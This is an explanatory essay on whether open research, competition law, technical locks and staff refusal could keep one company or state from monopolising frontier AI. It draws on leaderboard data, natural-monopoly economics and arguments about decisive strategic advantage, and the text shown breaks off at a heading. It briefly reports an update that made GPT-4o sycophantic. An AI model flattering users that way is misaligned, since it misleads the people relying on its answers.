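# Whether open research, antitrust law, technical protection and engineers' loyalties can stop one actor from monopolising advanced AI

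## What it would mean for one actor to monopolise advanced AI

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the frontier, which is the highest capability any developer has reached, whether or not the system is on sale. In late 2026, several companies work close to the frontier. One actor would have monopolised advanced AI if it held capability that nobody else could match or soon acquire.

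People who doubt that one actor could monopolise advanced AI usually appeal to one of four barriers. Researchers publish their methods, so a discovery in one laboratory soon reaches the others. Competition law forbids firms to monopolise. Technical locks determine who can copy or use a model. And the engineers a model depends on can refuse to obey an employer who means to misuse it. Whether any of these barriers would work depends on what it has to prevent, and "monopoly" can mean three different things.

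### Prices, capability and domination

In economics and law, a monopolist is a seller that can charge well above its costs because its customers have no good substitute. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, lists the harms that competition lawyers look for in the AI industry, including extractive prices, harm to downstream firms' innovation, and self-preferencing, where the owner of a platform favours its own products on it. The LPE Project, which publishes on law and political economy, gives the example of a cloud company that also builds AI models and could favour them over those of the customers who rent its computing power. Some market power of this kind already exists. The LPE Project describes TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, as having a monopoly over chip manufacturing, though TSMC has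 no frontier model of its own.

An actor has a capability monopoly when its AI can do important things that no one else's can, and rivals cannot soon catch up. A model that writes only slightly better code than the next one doesn't qualify, nor does a lead of six weeks. Prices are poor evidence of such a monopoly, because a developer could keep its best system for its own research and sell nothing. In a milder form of this, developers already routinely limit who can buy some systems. *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser in testing, and that OpenAI would supply it only to security customers it had approved.

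An argument that competition will limit market power can therefore fail to rule out a capability monopoly. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article, points out that if computing power keeps getting cheaper, more firms will be able to afford a "good enough" model and compete with the incumbents. That is a fair reason to expect low prices, but a model that is good enough for most customers may still be well behind the best one, and the argument doesn't address that gap.

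The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder might also have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

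The atomic bomb shows how different a capability monopoly can be from a decisive strategic advantage. The United States alone had the weapon from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, which was a capability monopoly by any reasonable definition. It arguably had a decisive strategic advantage too, had it been willing to bomb Soviet cities and replenish its small stock while the Soviet Union was off balance. But the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a great deal of territory and a large part of its army, and it is far from obvious that a handful of early bombs would have defeated it. The United States did not try, so we cannot know whether it would have succeeded, and the Soviet Union closed the gap in four years.

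The four barriers mainly concern one of the three conditions, the capability monopoly. Market power and its remedies are already familiar, and an actor that wanted to use AI to dominate the world would presumably need a capability monopoly first.

### Who the single actor could be

The obvious candidate is a company, which could govern part of the world without dominating all of it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) uses the phrase "private governance" for when a firm's contracts and technical choices set socially important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate, such as what research the terms of service permit or whose account the firm suspends.

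The other large candidate is a state, which can build its own system or pressure a company that already has one, so the line between state and company is not always clear. The Week's *Evening Review* (2026) described President Trump's push to restore Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, as an extraordinary government intervention in the workings of a corporation.

Finally, the actor may be a few people inside a company or a government, such as the executives or officials who control access to the model. The organisation would then formally hold the monopoly, but most of its members would have no more say than outsiders. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that many leaders of the frontier companies are thoughtful people in a difficult position, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance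 system". Who the actor is matters because each barrier works against some actors and not others. Competition law can restrain a company, but a state can change the law, and staff who refuse to cooperate mainly threaten leaders who depend on them.

### The inputs

Six inputs go into advanced AI, and an actor can monopolise it only by holding enough of them while others lack at least one.

- Ideas are the methods for designing, training and testing a model, including the many small tricks that keep a large project from failing. They are expensive to find and cheap to pass on.
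- Weights are the numbers learned in training, which together are the finished model. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it like any other file.
- Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. In practice it means specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and a great deal of electricity.
- Data are the texts, images, worked problems and records of use from which a model learns.
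- Skilled people find the ideas and know how to apply them. Much of what they know exists in no document.
- Money pays for the rest, usually long before any revenue arrives. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions.

Advanced AI uses compute in two ways, for training and for inference. In training, the developer passes a huge number of examples through the model and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch, using many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but each new answer uses compute again, and the number of chips an owner has limits how much work the model can do at one time. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the expense of training but still needs chips to use the model on a large scale.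 Two actors with identical weights can also have very unequal capability, if one can run a million copies and the other a thousand.

Compute is already unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China, and that newly added capacity doubles every nine months. Marciniak points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Counting models can therefore overstate the number of independent actors.

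### What each barrier would have to do

None of the four barriers acts on all six inputs. The table sets out which ones each barrier reaches and what success would require.

| Barrier | Input it acts on | What it would have to achieve | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | Ideas; also weights, where a developer releases them | Give rivals the leader's methods soon enough to matter, and to rivals with the compute to use them | Developers that stop publishing; a government that classifies the work |
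| Antitrust law | Money, compute and data, through control of mergers, exclusive contracts and exclusionary conduct | Stop or undo the conduct before the lead is beyond recovery | Authorities that bring no case; courts; a legislature that grants an exemption |
| Technical protection | Weights and compute | Prevent the owner from using the model in forbidden ways, by means the owner cannot remove | Whoever holds the keys, which is normally the owner |
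| Engineers' loyalties | Skilled people, and through them ideas and weights | Bring enough indispensable staff to refuse, leave or disclose in time | Employers, through dismissal, pay or secrecy; anyone who can replace the staff with AI |

The last column shows a problem, because a leading developer decides for itself whether to publish, writes its own employment contracts, and usually controls its own technical protections. Antitrust law is outside a company's control, since a company cannot repeal a statute, but it is not outside the government's control if the government is the single actor.

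Technical protection can help a monopolist as well as hinder one. A developer that keeps its weights on guarded servers and sells only the model's answers makes copying harder, which slows rivals and helps the developer keep whatever lead it has. Konwinski gives the example of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, which went further by adopting a policy that could silently worsen its product's responses to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems with them. Training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities is called distillation, and it is a cheap way to catch up. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected that it was altering the model's behaviour without informing users. Had the policy stayed and worked, it would have protected Anthropic's lead.

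A technical lock that restricts a model's owner makes a monopoly harder to keep. For example, a data centre's chips could require an outside body's signature to run a model above a certain scale, or the weights could stay encrypted unless several independent parties combine their keys. The owner would then have the model but could not use it freely. Only this kind of technical protection could prevent a monopoly. A lock against copying makes a monopoly easier to keep, although there may be good reasons to want one anyway, such as keeping the weights away from thieves who would use them for attacks.

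### The starting point in late 2026

The best public record of who leads comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, from March 2023 to the end of February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

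The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead having changed hands 17 times. That count is right for models but misleading for companies, because it includes changes between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place on 12 September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it for another 98, so the company led without a break for 194 days. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro and then its GPT-5 held first place for a combined 119 days. Changes between laboratories are a fairer measure of rivalry. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 of them up to a record score of 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026, or about one every three months since GPT-4 lost the lead.

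Epoch AI also counts any rise in the estimated score, however small, as a change at the top, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Near-ties are common. In its data to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 follows with 161.0, while the margin of error on each score spans more than ten points. Some of the 17 changes were therefore hardly changes, but such close scores are also evidence of rivalry.

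First place has moved at least twice since June, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and then to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart and colleagues give Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a record score of 174, against 169 for Astra. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a five-point gap equals roughly four months of ordinary progress. That is a respectable lead by recent standards and larger than the earlier trend would have predicted, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

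Other measures rank the same competitors in a slightly different order. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as PYMNTS reported, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place between them on 17 November and beat Fable 5.2 on tests of scientific research workflows and robotics. The ranking depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had already found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra topped the overall index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

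The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's edge over the pack has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. This is plausible as a claim about where the profits will go, but it is weaker evidence against a monopoly on capabilities. A developer with a small lead on an average of fifty tests could still be the only one with some very important ability, and a public index cannot include a model that its developer has shown to nobody.

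The development of leading AI models is also more concentrated by country than by company. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. All the companies that have led so far are therefore subject to the same government. The newsletter writer thezvi suggests in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities would have worse consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. This is one form of the view that dispersal is itself dangerous.

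As of late 2026, no actor is publicly known to hold a capability monopoly, and the four barriers have not yet had to break one up. It is unclear whether the rivalry between developers will last or whether one developer's lead will eventually grow faster than the others can close it.

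## How a lead over rivals grows, holds or closes

A developer's lead grows when it advances faster than its followers, and closes when they catch up by copying its work, hiring its staff, reading published research or stealing secrets. Economists and lawyers have mostly asked whether the costs of building AI favour a single supplier. Writers on AI risk have asked how large a lead would have to be to become decisive. The answers to both questions depend largely on how fast followers can catch up and how much it costs them.

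### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, deny that AI is such a market, but they state the usual test for one. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q, and suppose two firms divide the same output between them, so that Q = Q1 + Q2. The market is a natural monopoly if

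C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Economists call a cost function subadditive when one firm can supply the whole market for less than two or more firms could. If each firm has a fixed cost F and a running cost c per unit, one firm can supply a market of Q units for F + cQ. Two firms must each pay the fixed cost, so together they spend 2F + cQ. Railways are the usual example, because a second line between the same two towns duplicates the track without adding passengers.

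AI appears to have this cost structure, since a developer pays for training before it has any customers and each answer afterwards costs very little. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), before the release of ChatGPT, that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where they are very expensive to develop and where network effects are strong. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. In AI this is supposed to happen through data, as the developer trains on records of use, which improves the product and attracts more users. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman later applied the argument to large general-purpose models in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, suggesting that training costs may leave room for only a few models of each kind.

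The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that the fixed cost is rising. They cite estimates that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. If this continued while the market stayed the same size, the market could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and they thought it unclear whether the investment a developer needs would rise faster than the profits it can expect. They worry about a repeat of what happened with digital platforms in the early 2000s, when many entrants lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Fierce competition today is therefore weak evidence of how many firms will remain.

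### Falling costs and fast following

Goldstein and Salib first object that training costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at a speculative $1 billion and the cost of answering ChatGPT users' requests at perhaps $5 billion, against expected OpenAI revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. If $6 billion of costs can bring in that much revenue, it seems that more than one firm could afford to enter the industry.

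The inequality still holds with these figures, however. If F is $1 billion and running costs are $5 billion, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would need $7 billion. A single firm always has this advantage when there is any fixed cost and each extra answer costs the same. But the second firm adds only 17% to the total cost, and customers might be willing to pay that for a choice of suppliers. Goldstein and Salib also point out that once a factory reaches its capacity, a second firm may be able to expand supply more cheaply than the first. The same could be true when a developer runs short of chips or electricity. So AI might meet the definition of a natural monopoly at some level of output and still support several firms.

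The $1 billion estimate of fixed costs is probably too low. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually cover only the final run and leave out the trial runs used to find a design that works. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose a lot of money, and attribute the losses mainly to research, development and growth. But research is also a fixed cost, since a developer pays for it once however many customers it has. If research raised F to $5 billion, two firms would together spend 50% more than one.

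The more important part of Goldstein and Salib's reply is that they expect fast following, in which a rival reaches the front-runner's level some months later at a fraction of the cost. They give two reasons. The first is an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months as methods improve. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen this quickly, Goldstein and Salib argue, a competitor could have built another line very cheaply a few years after the first opened, and the railways would have been a much less troublesome monopoly.

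Their other reason is that capability rises only as a power law of compute. In a simple version, a model's average error is a × X^(−b), where X is the training compute and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, a developer that uses a tenth of the compute gets an error about 12% higher, and halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. A follower can therefore come close to the best model on a much smaller budget.

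The halving rate reduces the cost of training an equally good model by about 40% over six months, so matching a model that cost $1 billion would still cost around $600 million, and a tenfold saving would take more than two years. That rate alone doesn't support Goldstein and Salib's claim that a model as good as the best one costs little to train six months later. A follower that wants to save much more than 40% in that time must accept a somewhat worse model or obtain some of the leader's work.

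Costs at the frontier, however, are rising. Goldstein and Salib cite a second Epoch AI finding, from 2024, that the compute cost of the largest models doubles every eight months. If both trends hold, a follower eight months behind pays a quarter of what the leader is paying now, because its target originally cost half as much and the price of reaching that target has since halved. But the follower's own costs still double every eight months. If its budget stayed fixed, it would fall another six months behind each year. Fast following is therefore cheaper than leading, but it could still become too expensive for most organisations.

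The record does support Goldstein and Salib on entry and prices. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and had more money and computers than almost anyone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. GPT-4 also lost its long-held lead, and by November 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models that surpassed the original version. One was Elon Musk's xAI, which had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices fell too. Per million input tokens (the word fragments used to bill for text), OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor.

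This is good evidence against lasting market power, but not against a capability monopoly. Goldstein and Salib write that, since DeepSeek's entry, developers could charge monopoly prices only for tasks that GPT-5 could do and no open-weight model could. They find this reassuring because the set of such tasks keeps changing, so a developer can charge high prices for only a short time. But a developer that alone can do such tasks has a capability monopoly if the tasks are important enough. Goldstein and Salib also imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, and they describe those companies as immensely powerful even with profit margins of about 1%.

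### What DeepSeek's $5 million paid for

The most common example of fast following is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights. OpenAI said GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which performed far better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. By Goldstein and Salib's own figures, that is about a twentieth of GPT-4's cost, and V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4. At one point, however, they describe it as a tenth of the cost, just a year later.

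At the assumed halving rate, matching GPT-4 after 21 months should have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek's figure for V3, a better model, is $5 million, about a third of that. Either DeepSeek was unusually efficient, or its figure leaves out much of V3's cost.

Dylan Patel and colleagues at the newsletter SemiAnalysis have argued for the second explanation, saying that the quoted cost excludes the research DeepSeek needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib concede this, but reply that OpenAI had research costs too, which one could equally add to the figure for GPT-4. They also argue that now DeepSeek has done the research, anyone can replicate a model at V3's level for around $5 million.

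The first answer is a fair comparison of the two models, because both figures then leave out the same kind of expense. It doesn't measure a new competitor's total spending, which would include salaries, failed experiments and access to chips. Without a published recipe, a company would probably need more than $5 million to build its own V3.

The second answer is right about V3, but only because DeepSeek published a technical report. Had DeepSeek kept the method secret, the next follower would have had to rediscover it or hire someone who knew it. The low cost of following is therefore partly a result of open research, not a separate protection that would remain if developers stopped publishing. The example also covers only a level of capability that the frontier has since passed.

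### Whether users' data keeps the leader ahead

The natural monopoly argument's claim about data has held up less well than its claim about costs. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human-produced text. Goldstein and Salib argue that the most important method is now reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. In mathematics, for instance, a model might produce hundreds of long attempts at a question whose answer a computer can check. Most are wrong at first. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely, and the model tries again. Progress then depends on how many good problems and virtual environments the engineers can build, and the number of customers matters little.

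Goldstein and Salib add that more user data can make a model worse if developers train too much on users' preferences. As a sign of this, they cite OpenAI's finding in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Korinek and Vipra are more worried about concentration, but they agree that user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, which found that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) similarly calls fears about control of data overstated.

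Others still expect user data to matter. Narechania and Sitaraman thought that network effects could be significant for models that rely on continual or reinforcement learning. Goldstein and Salib infer nearly the opposite from the same technique. The disagreement is partly about where the training problems come from. Developers can check answers to mathematical questions without users, but many jobs have no set of correct answers to check against. Goldstein and Salib consider a model that learns an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. They can't rule out a return to user data of this kind, but they doubt that developers would be short of it. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), the economist Reiko Aoki lists network effects among the features common to every level of the AI industry.

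User data now seems to give the leader a modest advantage. This advantage could grow if developers turn to work that they can observe only at their customers' premises.

### Whether temporary monopolies help

Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power would not be bad. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work implies that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to push them forward but can still profit from what they invent. A developer that advances the frontier earns high profits for a few months, until followers compete them away and it must advance again. By this reasoning, today's mix of about four leaders and many fast followers may be close to ideal.

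If followers could copy each new model within a week, few investors would pay for the next one. A monopoly would be less of a threat, but progress would probably be slower. Some people would welcome the slowdown.

Natural monopoly theory instead suggests letting one provider dominate and regulating its prices and service, as governments have done with electricity grids. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster for AI, because nobody can predict which research will succeed and the best way to find out is to let many companies make large bets. Utility regulation would also leave the capability in one organisation's hands, even if it protects customers from high prices.

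### Who owns the compute

Goldstein and Salib confine their conclusion to the market for models. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, and say they are agnostic about how those will develop. This limit is reasonable for an essay on competition law, but a capability monopoly could begin in any of these markets, because a follower with a good training method still needs computing power to use it.

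Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the cloud infrastructure that others rent. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* put Amazon's share at more than 30% and Microsoft's near 20%, with Google further behind. All three also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. Even fewer firms supply the chips. Korinek and Vipra cite a Wells Fargo estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in February 2024. That figure excludes the specialised processors that Google designs for itself, and AMD and Intel are also trying to win business from Nvidia.

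More than one organisation can pay for frontier training, and investors have been willing to back challengers to Google. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion in a single funding round, with Amazon and Nvidia among the investors, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Google can finance its own work from annual revenue that has passed $400 billion. These amounts are far beyond the reach of a university or an ordinary start-up.

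But a chip or cloud company that has invested in one developer has another reason to favour that developer over its rivals. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 OpenAI insisted that its new investors, who included Nvidia, not invest in its rivals. Owning compute also helps a developer hire, because researchers like to work where they can run large experiments. The company with the most chips may therefore gain skilled people too, and a newcomer can't quickly get either with money alone.

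### How large a lead would be decisive

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead of a few months could let one actor dominate the world if technology were advancing fast enough. He was answering people who believed that gradual progress, which forecasters call a soft takeoff, would prevent this. They expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with innovations spread among so many competitors that none could overpower the rest.

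He first argued from military history that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era would have had a decisive strategic advantage. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 could have defeated the entire world of about 1910. If progress is 10 times faster, three years should bring as much change as 30 did then, and if it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years should. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years might then be decisive, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

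The leader would have to keep its lead for several years, and Kokotajlo offered a simple model of how it might. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. The leader can use its own hoard and everything others publish, while its rivals can use only the published ideas and their own. The leader can therefore pull further ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, though many people had assumed it would have to. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, since people and institutions would remain much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to dominate in a soft takeoff.

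Some months later he noticed that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). If every project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, its rivals need three years to catch up. If every project then becomes 10 times faster, the rivals can find 300 ideas in less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

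Kokotajlo compares AI projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in time shrinks a great deal.

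A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. That would not make the original argument work, because a leader that starts with a lead of three years' worth of ideas, measured at the old pace, and needs 30 years' worth must still increase its lead tenfold. Kokotajlo accepted that holding a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

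His revised list of factors is a useful inventory of what could change a lead:

| Shortens the lead | Lengthens the lead |
|---|---|
| A project that doesn't sell its innovations earns less, and projects that do sell may overtake it | Only the leader can use the innovations it hoards |
| Spies, hackers, leakers and defectors pass on its secrets | A large company can hinder rivals, for example by lobbying for rules that make entry harder |
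| General progress speeds up, so followers cover the same distance in less time (the factor he had missed) | A known leader attracts talent and investment |
| | More users may bring more data and further advantages |

Kokotajlo kept part of his conclusion. He thought that if one corporation did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He did not explain how he arrived at 30%, so the figure is best read as a judgement. He also reported that Paul Christiano, the researcher whose view of gradual progress he had been disputing, found such an advantage plausible for a major nation but not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not defeat a government in war, because it might gain control of one through lobbying and political activism backed by superior technology.

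Another reader distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. The tall kind seems closer to how leads in AI might arise, because a developer that concentrates on one field could be years ahead there and level with rivals elsewhere.

### AI research by AI, and leads that nobody can see

Under the corrected argument, the leader can still increase its lead by becoming faster than everyone else. Korinek and Vipra call one version of this an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and help with research, so a laboratory with a better internal model will build its next model sooner, and that model will help it more. Google reported in 2024 that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code.

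A leader can use its AI to speed up its own research, but whether this widens its lead depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, a model that doubles researchers' output only keeps progress steady. Followers also benefit from AI assistance, and those that can buy access to the leader's best model may gain nearly as much from it as the leader does. To keep that benefit to itself, the leader would have to withhold the model.

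Withholding a model also hides part of the lead from public rankings. Suppose a developer releases a model five months after finishing it. A rival finishes an equally good model eight months after the first developer did, and releases it a month later. The public sees a lead of four months when the real one was eight. Korinek and Vipra observed that OpenAI repeatedly released an improved model soon after a competitor took first place, and suggested that the timing might not be a coincidence. OpenAI may have had better models in reserve, or it may have hurried to finish them.

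A company earns nothing from customers on a model it keeps secret, which limits how long most companies can wait to release one. Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support a leading project for around five years without much revenue. That was easier to imagine in 2019, when the losses he had in mind were around a billion dollars a year. A company could also sell an older model and use the newest one only for its own research, which would bring in money while concealing the lead.

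### A simple model of the lead

The forces above fit into one equation. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding or a forecast. Let G be the lead in months of ordinary progress, s the leader's speed, f the speed at which followers advance by their own efforts, and d the catch-up rate, or the share of the lead that followers close each month by copying, hiring, reading or stealing. A speed of 1 means one month of ordinary progress per calendar month. Then

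dG/dt = s − f − d × G.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the lead changes. The leader adds s − f each month, and followers remove a fraction d of whatever lead exists. A larger lead gives them more to copy, so the amount they recover rises with G until it equals s − f. At that point the lead stops changing, at

G = (s − f) / d.

| Case | s | f | d | Lead, in months of ordinary progress | Calendar months followers need to cover it |
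|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 | 4 |
| Leader twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 12 | 6 |
| Leader twice as fast, catch-up rate halved | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 24 | 12 |
| Everyone ten times faster | 10 | 5 | 0.125 | 40 | 4 |

In the starting case, followers advance half a month each month through their own work and another half by catching up, which is enough to match the leader's pace. If the leader doubles its speed, the lead triples to 12 months of ordinary progress. In calendar time it rises only from four months to six, because the followers have more to copy and are moving faster too. If the leader also halves the catch-up rate by keeping secrets better, the lead then doubles.

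The last row reproduces Kokotajlo's correction. When everyone becomes ten times faster, the lead in ideas grows tenfold but the calendar lead stays at four months. This assumes that followers still close one eighth of the lead each month, as they might if leaks and hiring continued at human speed. At 100 times the ordinary pace, with the same catch-up rate, the lead would be 400 months of ordinary progress, or about 33 years. The calendar lead would still be four months, but by Kokotajlo's original reckoning it would be decisive. How much catching up accelerates along with research is therefore very important, and he was unsure of this.

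So far the lead always settles. It need not do so if being ahead makes the leader faster, as in the intelligence feedback loop. Suppose that s = 1 + kG, where k is the extra speed the leader gains from each month of lead. The equation becomes

dG/dt = 1 − f + (k − d) × G.

If k is smaller than d, each additional month of lead helps followers catch up more than it helps the leader pull away, and the lead settles at (1 − f) / (d − k). With f = 0.5, d = 0.125 and k = 0.0625, this is eight months. If k equals d, the lead keeps growing by half a month every month. If k is larger than d, the lead grows faster and faster. Real research would presumably run into limits eventually, such as a shortage of chips, but by then followers might be unable to catch up.

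Small changes matter most when k is close to d. With k at 0.1 and d at 0.125, the lead settles at 20 months, but if d falls to 0.1, the lead grows without limit. A developer could lower d this much by publishing less or guarding its models more carefully, without making its AI any better at research.

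## Whether published research lets rivals catch up

Published research helps followers catch up faster because they get the leader's ideas without hiring its staff or stealing its files. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, overtook Google with models built on the transformer design that Google had published. Whether this could happen again depends on how much the leading developers still publish and whether their rivals have enough compute to use it.

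### How publication spreads capability

A paper explains a method and reports how well it worked, so readers can skip most of the attempts that failed. Published code fills in details that the paper leaves out, and other researchers can run and modify it straight away. At conferences they can ask the inventors about anything still unclear. Staff who change jobs also take ideas with them, and an employer can't stop that as easily as it can stop publishing.

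Even a bare announcement that a model has some new ability helps rivals, because it shows them that the ability is possible and makes it easier to get a budget for pursuing it. Revealing the general approach also shortens their search. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to produce the ability, only one works, and testing each takes a month. A laboratory that tries them in random order will need 10.5 months on average. A full paper reduces this to one month. If the inventor reveals only the general approach, and this leaves four candidates, the search takes 2.5 months on average. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests why a developer that keeps its recipe secret may still help rivals considerably.

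### Why companies publish

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) lists several reasons why a company might publish discoveries it could have kept to itself. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and the most capable young ones have the most to gain from it, so a company that forbids it will find them harder to hire. Companies also do original research partly to develop the ability to understand and use other people's research, an ability economists call absorptive capacity.

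A company may also lose little by publishing. Rivals take time to copy an idea, and the inventor can profit in the meantime. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that finds a way to extract ore it previously couldn't reach, and so profits from its own deposits even if other companies copy the technique.

The mining example implies that an AI developer with far more compute than its rivals can publish without losing its lead, because it will gain more from any new method than they will. It may therefore be most willing to share its ideas when they do least to help others catch up. The other reasons for publishing get weaker as secrets become more valuable. A company can pay more to researchers who dislike secrecy, or let them publish only their less important work.

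A law could instead require every developer to publish. Bostrom thought a company's own decision to be more open would probably speed up research, but he couldn't say whether a general rule would. Such a rule would spread ideas faster but make inventions less profitable, so companies might invest less in research.

### How openness could prevent capture by a small group

Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing methods promptly. His argument about monopoly starts from the idea that the quality of a developer's AI depends on its algorithms, compute and data. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. More of them should then be able to work near the frontier, and any one of them becomes less likely to grow powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

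Publishing research can reduce a leader's advantage in methods, but not its advantage in physical compute. A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. As a rough calculation, if the leader has ten times a follower's physical compute and its methods are four times as efficient, its effective compute is 40 times the follower's. Publishing all its methods would reduce that ratio to ten, which is the remaining gap in physical compute. If the two Epoch AI trends that Goldstein and Salib cite both hold, effective compute at the frontier quadruples every eight months. At that rate, publication would shorten the leader's lead from about 21 months to about 13.

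Bostrom was less worried about differences in compute, because he thought a single company was less likely to control most of the world's computing power than to make a critical discovery and keep it secret. Compute was spread fairly widely across countries, anyone with money could buy it, and governments could control it to some extent. If everyone had the same algorithms, influence over AI would therefore follow existing wealth and political power more closely. People who trust existing governments and elites more than whichever laboratory happens to make the breakthrough should prefer that outcome.

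His belief that compute is widely distributed between countries now looks wrong, because so much of it is in the United States. But no single developer is known to hold most of the world's compute, so his comparison may still be right.

### When one last idea decides the race

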